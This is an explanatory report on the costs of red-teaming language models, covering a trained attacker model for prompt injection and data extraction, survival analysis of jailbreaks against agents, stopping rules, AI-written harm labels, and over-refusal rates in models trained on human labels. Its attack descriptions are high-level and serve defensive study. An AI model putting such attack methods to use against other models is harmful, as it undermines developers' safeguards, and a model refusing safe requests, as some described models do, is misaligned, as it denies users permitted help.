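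Mulla and colleagues suggest having people find promising ideas and software try variations on them. FAR.AI's results support this advice, since one person's choices made the automated search much more productive. On Crucible, however, users who combined manual and automated work solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who relied on software alone. Many users who combined them may have turned to software only after failing by hand, in which case their challenges were probably harder.

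### An attacker that takes training

Software that recombines known attacks is cheap to build but finds nothing in the best-defended models. OpenAI took a more expensive approach and trained a model to be the attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training GPT-5.5 by reinforcement learning against a varied set of defending models, including OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. The attacker earned a reward when it made a defender fail. The defenders earned rewards for resisting and for finishing their assigned tasks, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything.

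GPT-Red mainly practiced prompt injection, as did the entrants in the later agent contest. Its training took about as much computing as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The paper gives no dollar figure but calls the training the largest published run of its kind for safety.

Training an attacker model turns a cost that rises with every failure into one that the developer mostly pays in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that training the attacker costs $5 million and that each failure it finds then costs $5. The attacker would pay for itself after about 111,000 failures if people could find them for $50 each, or after about 26,000 if the alternative were experts at $200 per failure. The later agent contest produced 8,648 successes in three weeks. A trained attacker therefore makes financial sense mainly for a developer that needs failures in bulk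 as training data, which is how OpenAI used GPT-Red on GPT-5.6.

The cost of training an attacker may also recur. OpenAI had built weaker versions of GPT-Red for each main model since GPT-5.2, using more computing each time. If every new model needs a stronger attacker, the cost per failure can keep rising even if nobody works more hours. The formula in the first section leaves out the computing used to retrain the chat model, but it should include the computing used to train the attacker, because that spending replaces testers' wages.

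Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the agent contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human entrants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could try attacks on the target first. GPT-Red did best, beating the people by a wide margin. The comparison is between success rates, so it doesn't show which method costs less per failure found. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

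In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to extract data in ten scenarios, and the researchers plotted the failures each model found against the amount of text it had generated. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding failures. So GPT-Red's special training adds little while easy failures remain. A developer could start each round with a model that lacks this training and switch to the expensive attacker once the easy failures run out.

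### What retraining did to the trained attacker

The success rate of GPT-Red's attacks in the contest scenarios fell with each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onward, to below 4% for GPT-5.6, or more than 25 attempts per success on average. The tests did not include the finished product's filters, so a real attacker would probably need more attempts.

On harder tests that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. At those rates, an attacker would need about two to nine attempts per success. One of the tests used the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, after GPT-5.6 had trained on the weaker half. None of the human-written attacks from the contest still worked once the researchers discounted a grading error. How hard GPT-5.6 appears to break therefore depends heavily on which attacks a developer counts.

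Automated attackers can be saved and rerun, which makes it easier to tell a better attacker from a better defender. Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both at different stages of training and tested them against each other. Later attackers were better at breaking almost every version of the defender, including the earlier ones. Dinan's team made the same kind of comparison in 2019 by keeping its original classifier as a fixed standard, but human attackers can't return to the skill level they had three months earlier. With an automated attacker, a developer can run last year's version on this year's model. If its success rate has fallen while the new attacker's has held steady, both the attacker and the model have improved.

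GPT-Red's training record shows why a single line can mislead. The attacker's success rate against one defender fell when the defender learned to resist the attacker's current approach, and recovered when the attacker found another. A developer who measured the cost of finding failures just after a dip would think the model had become very hard to break, but most of that gain would be gone a little later.

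The variety of defenders also affected what the attacker found. When OpenAI trained the attacker against a single defender, it settled on a narrow set of approaches. After a run against nine different defenders, attacks that had beaten one often failed against the others. Using more defenders probably takes more compute, but it should produce more distinct failures instead of many copies of the same one.

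### Time to the first failure

Attack software usually has a budget, and a search that uses it up without success is a censored result. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before some patients have relapsed, and they handle it with survival analysis. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same methods to measure how quickly software gets AI agents to help with harmful tasks.

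They ran 44 harmful scenarios in four wordings each, for a total of 176 tests per model. For each test, their software wrote up to ten attack strategies, pursued each for up to ten conversation turns, and stopped at the first success. Each test's result is the number of the strategy that worked, or "more than ten" if none did.

The discovery curve, Dis(*s*), is the share of tests in which one of the first *s* strategies worked. Adding the ten values gives a summary that Talokar and colleagues call restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD):

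RMJD = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(10)

A higher RMJD means failures turn up sooner. In the invented example below, the attacks eventually succeed in 60% of the tests on both models. Against model A they succeed on the first strategy or not at all, while against model B each strategy succeeds in another 6% of the tests.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Broken after 1 strategy | 60% | 6% |
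| Broken after 5 strategies | 60% | 30% |
| Broken after 10 strategies | 60% | 60% |
| RMJD | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Average strategies used per test | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Strategies per failure found | 7.7 | 12.2 |

Both models have the same plain success rate, but finding a failure in model B takes almost 60% more work. The last two rows are calculated from the curve. With a limit of ten strategies, the average number used is 10 − RMJD + Dis(10), and dividing it by Dis(10) gives the strategies per failure. Multiplying that by the price of running one strategy gives the cost per discovered failure, including unsuccessful tests.

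The software broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 26% to 32% of its English tests, depending on whether the wording named the tools the agent should use. The remaining results, roughly 70%, were censored. RMJD can include them because it measures only what happened within the budget. For the same reason, developers can't compare an RMJD calculated over ten strategies with one calculated over five.

Most of the results came from the first five strategies. On a score from 0 to 100 for how much of the harmful task the agent completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 28.0 with five strategies and 32.3 with ten. For each of the five models Talokar and colleagues tested, the second five strategies added only 3 to 5 points. The choice of software mattered more. Another attack program, designed for chatbots, reached only 2.2 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five strategies. A developer who relied on it would have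 badly underestimated how often the model could fail.

Talokar and colleagues compare conditions using the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works when all earlier ones have failed. If the hazard is 20% in one condition and 10% in another, the hazard ratio is 0.5. They estimate the ratio by comparing each scenario with itself under different conditions, so an unusually easy or hard scenario doesn't distort the result. They compared attacks in English with attacks in six other languages on three models, and only 5 of the 18 hazard ratios differed clearly from 1.

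The same calculation would work for red-teaming rounds, with the round in place of the language. If the scenarios and the attack software stay the same, a ratio of 0.5 means that each strategy is about half as likely to break the retrained model. The method assumes that the ratio is the same for the first strategy as for the tenth, which would be wrong if retraining stopped the obvious attacks but not the subtler ones.

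A low ratio doesn't always mean a safer model. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, the ratio for attacks in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, apparently because the agent used its tools less well in that language and failed to finish the harmful task. Talokar and colleagues also tested how well the models handled harmless tasks in each language. Developers should repeat this check whenever a new version seems harder to break.

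Dollars or hours would be a better unit than strategies for budgeting, because a strategy can take one turn or ten. The method works just as well with human testers. Anthropic's discovery times for its filters came only from testers who succeeded. If it had also recorded when the others gave up, it could have drawn a discovery curve for each version of the filter that included the hours unsuccessful testers spent.

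## Budgets: when relabeling stops and what replaces it

A safety team with a fixed number of paid hours finds fewer failures as its model improves. On Llama 2's 7B model, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 violating prompts per person-hour, so 1,000 hours would yield 1,800 at the first rate and 450 at the last. Finding 1,800 at the last rate would take 4,000 hours, which would cost $100,000 at the hypothetical wage of $25 an hour.

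The labels lose value at the same time. Suppose testers write ten prompts an hour and raters compare two answers to each, at $1 a comparison. Of Meta's safety comparisons that contained an unsafe answer, about a third (18 of every 53) paired it with a safe one. If that share held in both rounds, 1,000 hours would buy the following:

| 1,000 hours of testing (illustrative) | At γ = 1.8 | At γ = 0.45 |
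|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Comparisons with two safe answers | 8,200 | 9,550 |
| Comparisons of a safe answer with an unsafe one | About 610 | About 150 |
| Spending on testers and labels | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Cost of each safe-unsafe comparison | $57 | $229 |

In the later round, more than 95% of the labeling money would go to pairs with two safe answers, which Meta's safety reward model could rank only slightly better than chance. The number of useful pairs might fall less than fourfold, since a better model may fail less consistently and so give one safe and one unsafe answer more often when it does fail. The team could also send raters only the pairs that its cost model scores as doubtful. That would cut the labeling bill, but raters would never see the failures that the cost model misses.

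### When to stop

A budget set in hours doesn't tell a team whether the last hour was worth paying for. The economic answer is to continue while the expected harm avoided by the next find exceeds its marginal cost:

- expected harm avoided = conversations × chance of the failure in each × harm each time × chance that retraining fixes it
- marginal cost = hourly cost of testing and labeling ÷ new failures found per hour

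The invented chat model from the theory section shows how the two sides change. It has 10 common failures, 100 uncommon ones and 1,000 rare ones, and each attempt costs $2. Suppose users have a million conversations with the model before the next version replaces it, they hit each failure at the same rate as testers, and retraining always works.

| Stage | Cost of the next find | Harmful answers it prevents | Harm per answer that justifies the search |
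|---|---|---|---|
| Before any retraining | $18 | About 9,000 | $0.002 |
| Common failures fixed | $182 | About 91 | $2 |
| Uncommon failures fixed too | $2,000 | 1 | $2,000 |

The cost of finding a failure rises tenfold at each stage, but the harm per answer needed to justify that cost rises a thousandfold, because later failures are also rarer in use. If each harmful answer did $10 of harm, the developer should pay for the second stage and stop before the third. A team that tracks only its cost per discovered failure will underestimate how quickly the return falls.

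The answer depends heavily on the type of harm. An insult probably does less than $2,000 of harm, while an answer that helps someone build a weapon could do vastly more. The same testers working at the same rate should stop looking for insults long before they stop looking for weapons advice, so a single budget would suit neither search. Users also don't hit failures at random, because someone who finds a one-in-a-million failure can post it online and make it common.

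Neither side of the rule is well measured. Developers don't publish how often users encounter a given failure, and the harm from bad medical advice has no market price. Feffer and colleagues found that none of their six cases disclosed the full monetary cost. Crowdworkers' hourly rates were usually public, but the costs of expert teams weren't, even for the two developers that mentioned six or seven months of red teaming before release. Feffer and colleagues consider publishing cost figures fairly low-risk and suggest using them to decide which risks to work on.

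Monitoring after release can supply some of the missing numbers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares red teaming to acceptance testing in software and argues that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem. If a developer can spot and fix a failure after 100,000 conversations instead of a million, finding it before release prevents a tenth as much harm, and the second stage is worth paying for only if a harmful answer does at least $20 of harm. Developers with good monitoring therefore have reason to stop earlier, at least for harms they can tolerate a few times.

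### A safer model or a tired search

The rule favors stopping when the cost per find rises, but the cost also rises when testers run out of ideas, and stopping then leaves the failures in place. Rising counts can also mislead. The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns that more harmful outputs may only mean that a company has expanded its testing.

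*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* offers a way to work out how much an unsuccessful search tells us. Let *q₁* be the chance that the search finds harm in a model with elevated risk, and *q₀* the chance that it does so in a model with acceptable risk. If the search finds nothing, the odds that the model is risky change by a factor of

(1 − *q₁*) ÷ (1 − *q₀*)

For an effective team with *q₁* = 0.9 and *q₀* = 0.1, the factor is one ninth, so an empty report should lower a developer's estimate of the chance that the model is risky from 50% to 10%. If the team becomes less effective and *q₁* falls to 0.3, the same report lowers the estimate only from 50% to 44%, and the round costs just as much. If *q₁* and *q₀* are equal, the result gives no evidence about safety, however often the search succeeds.

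Few teams know their own *q₁*, but they can check whether it is falling by attacking an old version again. At Llama 2's rates, spending 100 of the round's 1,000 hours on the earliest version should yield about 180 violating prompts, give or take 26. If the testers find only 120, they have got worse, and their decline explains part of the fall in γ on the new version. Those 100 hours would have found about 45 violating prompts on the new version, a tenth of the round's yield, but losing them seems less harmful than stopping for the wrong reason.

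The same arithmetic can tell a developer when to stop adding fixed test prompts. Suppose it wants to show that a harm has fallen from a rate *p* to a fraction *r* of that rate. The number of prompts that the model must answer safely is about

*n* = −ln τ ÷ (*p* × (1 − *r*))

where τ is the factor by which the result should cut the odds that the harm rate is still *p*. To halve those odds for a harm that should have dropped from 1% to 0.5%, the developer needs 138 prompts. For a harm that should have dropped from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000, it needs about 139,000, which at $1 per judgment costs $139,000. With a ceiling of 100,000 prompts, no clean result could halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000.

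A developer can do this calculation before buying any labels. For very rare harms, it will usually be better to spend the money on skilled people instead. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000, one search by the sharp team above provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts. These figures assume independent trials and use illustrative values for *q₁* and *q₀*, since nobody has measured them for a real red team.

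### What developers say about stopping

No large AI developer seems to have published a red-teaming budget, a cap on safety labels or a rule for ending a campaign in a system card or safety framework from 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's system cards give durations for some tests but don't explain why testing ended when it did. Meta expected further red teaming to make Llama 2 more robust, so it evidently released the model before red teaming had stopped producing improvements.

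Academic teams are more open about this. Wallace's group ended its 20-round experiment because accuracy was leveling off, whereas Scale AI's testers stopped working on the biology questions when they reached a 240-hour limit.

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who red-team generative AI, suggests why companies rarely have an explicit rule for when to stop. Red teaming often comes as "the last pass," when development is typically complete and any finding may force costly rework, so the release date probably ends the campaign. The study also describes organizations that take on regulatory duties and then test only to the minimum set by outside authorities, for example by working from lists of sensitive keywords. A team can stop once it meets that minimum, regardless of how many failures its testers are still finding.

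In the cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while experts had fewer limits on time or computing. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues want organizers to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable for the weakness being tested, and to state whether the exercise has a time limit. A company that published its acceptable risk level and any time limit would come close to publishing a stopping criterion.

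### Harm labels written by a model

A developer that stops buying human labels of harm can still retrain its model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chat model at Anthropic without any such labels, using 16 short written principles instead. In the first stage, the model answered an attack prompt, then criticized and rewrote its answer four times, each time according to a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

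In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate model received one of the principles and chose the less harmful answer, as a crowdworker would have done. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 harm comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a scoring model, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

At $1 a label, human labels for those harm comparisons would have cost about $183,000. The project still relied on crowdworkers, who had written 42,496 of the attack prompts and made 8,135 comparisons to test how harmless the finished models were. A language model wrote the other 140,335 attack prompts for the harm comparisons and 491,142 more for the reinforcement learning, so people wrote about 6% of all the attack prompts.

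Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm labels. Part of this advantage came from a change in instructions. Workers labeling the earlier training data were told only to pick the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive ones. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues asked workers to prefer answers that engaged with the request over equally harmless evasions. The human labels were therefore out of date by the time of the test, unlike the AI labels. Being able to relabel everything overnight is a fair advantage, but the comparison doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people with current instructions.

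Too much training on AI labels also made the model harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage this. With human labels, they would have had to brief the workers again and buy new comparisons.

### Rules that change with the policy

Human labels record the safety policy in force when raters made them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which some annotators ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries. To correct such a preference, a developer often has to relabel old data or collect more.

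Their method breaks the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer is judgmental." A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The training score is then

total score = helpfulness score + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

where each φ is one of those probabilities, or a combination of them, and each *w* is a weight. The weights are so few that a laptop can fit them in minutes, using answers that a model wrote to be good or bad in known ways. If the policy changes, researchers edit the statements and fit the weights again.

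The researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grading model's instructions, while experienced annotators rated about 23,500 answers, four for each of 5,871 training prompts. The saving is smaller than those counts suggest, because the researchers had to check several statements for each of the 518 answers. If that took ten minutes per answer at the assumed expert wage of $100 an hour, it would cost about $8,600, compared with $23,500 for the ratings at $1 each.

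Researchers who didn't know which model had written which answer then judged the results on 353 prompts:

| Safety training | Answers with disallowed content | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human labels | 0% | 15.3% |
| Rule-based rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% |

Mu and colleagues summarize each result as an F1 score, which balances safety against willingness to answer. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, and the model trained on human labels scored 91.7. But F1 weights unsafe answers and false refusals equally. If a developer considers a percentage point of unsafe answers more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of false refusals, the model trained on human labels is better.

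On harder prompts, the human labels had a clearer advantage in safety. The researchers took 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and checked the models' answers with two classifiers. OpenAI's moderation model flagged 4.1% of the answers from the rule-trained model and 1.0% from the one trained on human labels. Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged 4.8% and 1.2%. Finding one failure therefore took 21 to 24 attempts with the rules and 81 to 99 with human labels. A developer who switched from human labels to rules between rounds could need about three-quarters fewer attempts per failure, even with the same testers and harm policy. Some of the extra resistance from human labels came from refusing too much, which also made Llama 2 look harder to break.

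However, when the team cut the human data to 518 answers so that both methods used the same amount of human work, the resulting model did slightly worse than the rule-trained one on both safety and false refusals. Adding rules to a scoring model trained on outdated safety data also improved safety and reduced false refusals by 10%.

The model trained on the first set of human labels refused every safe request in the evaluation, because only a third of the safe training prompts included a refusal that annotators had rated poorly. The team discovered this only after training the model and repaired the data by hand. A mistake in a rule is quicker to fix, since the change applies to all the data at once.

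The rules need a very capable grading model. Average accuracy on the yes-or-no statements was 94% for a grader about the size of GPT-4, 75% for the next size down and 44% for the smallest. The rules suit policies that a developer can spell out, such as how to refuse a request for criminal advice, but Mu and colleagues expect more trouble with subjective qualities such as good writing.

### Generated attacks and separate filters

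Rules and AI labels automate the judging of answers, and *MTSA* also automates writing the prompts that draw out harmful ones, using an attacking model. In each of three rounds, the system samples 600 attack goals from a pool of 2,073 that the researchers filtered from existing red-teaming datasets. It can keep producing variations on those goals without paying testers, but it doesn't search for kinds of harm missing from the pool.

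Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that manual red teaming remains critical for finding new kinds of attack, while partly or fully automated methods are increasingly common and blur the difference between red teaming and benchmarking. Large developers now use both. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and also hired four organizations to test the model, and Meta combined generated attacks with human labels for Llama 3.

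Putting a filter around the chat model is another way to avoid relabeling. Anthropic's classifiers learn from machine-written examples, so when the policy changes, developers edit the written rules and generate new examples without changing the chat model. The chat model's own failures therefore remain, and anyone who runs it without the filter gets no protection. This matters most for open models such as Llama, which users can run on their own machines. A filter also adds computing to every request, whereas a developer pays for labels once per round.

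### Blind spots

Attacks and labels produced by models may reflect those models' blind spots. If one model writes the attacks and a similar one labels the answers, a harm that neither recognizes will not appear in the data. The cost of finding each failure will rise as the known harms disappear, and this will look like evidence of safety even if unrecognized harms remain.

Suppose a human rater misses 10% of harmful answers and a grading model also misses 10%. If three people rate each answer and their misses are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. If the grading model rates each answer three times and always overlooks the same type of harm, it still misses 10%, so paying for more of its labels doesn't help, even if they are cheap.

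Feffer and colleagues found a real case of the problem when language models red-teamed themselves. The classifiers that judged the answers had been trained on existing datasets, which covered only certain types of offensive reply. Mu and colleagues concede that their automated tests may share errors with their training, because both used the same rules. They also warn that moving feedback from people to models reduces supervision and could magnify the models' biases.

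Their own results are mildly reassuring. On the WildChat requests, the rules flagged 4.0% of the rule-trained model's answers, close to the 4.1% and 4.8% flagged by the two other classifiers. If the grading model had missed many failures of the model it trained, the other classifiers should have flagged many more. But those classifiers are also automated, and OpenAI's moderation model had selected the test prompts, so any harm it doesn't detect would be missing from the test.

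People also have blind spots, as the hotline example shows, and Anthropic's crowdworkers often couldn't tell whether a weapons answer was accurate. The objection is therefore a weak argument for having people label everything, but a strong one against letting the same model write the attacks, grade the answers and measure the result.

A cheaper safeguard is to have people audit a random sample of the answers that the software passed as safe. If they check 300 answers and find none harmful, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the passed answers are harmful. The audit costs $300 at $1 per answer, but $15,000 if a specialist spends half an hour on each at $100 an hour. It is therefore most expensive in fields that need specialists, such as biology, where FAR.AI's automated judges also missed more of the successful attacks than they did in cybersecurity.
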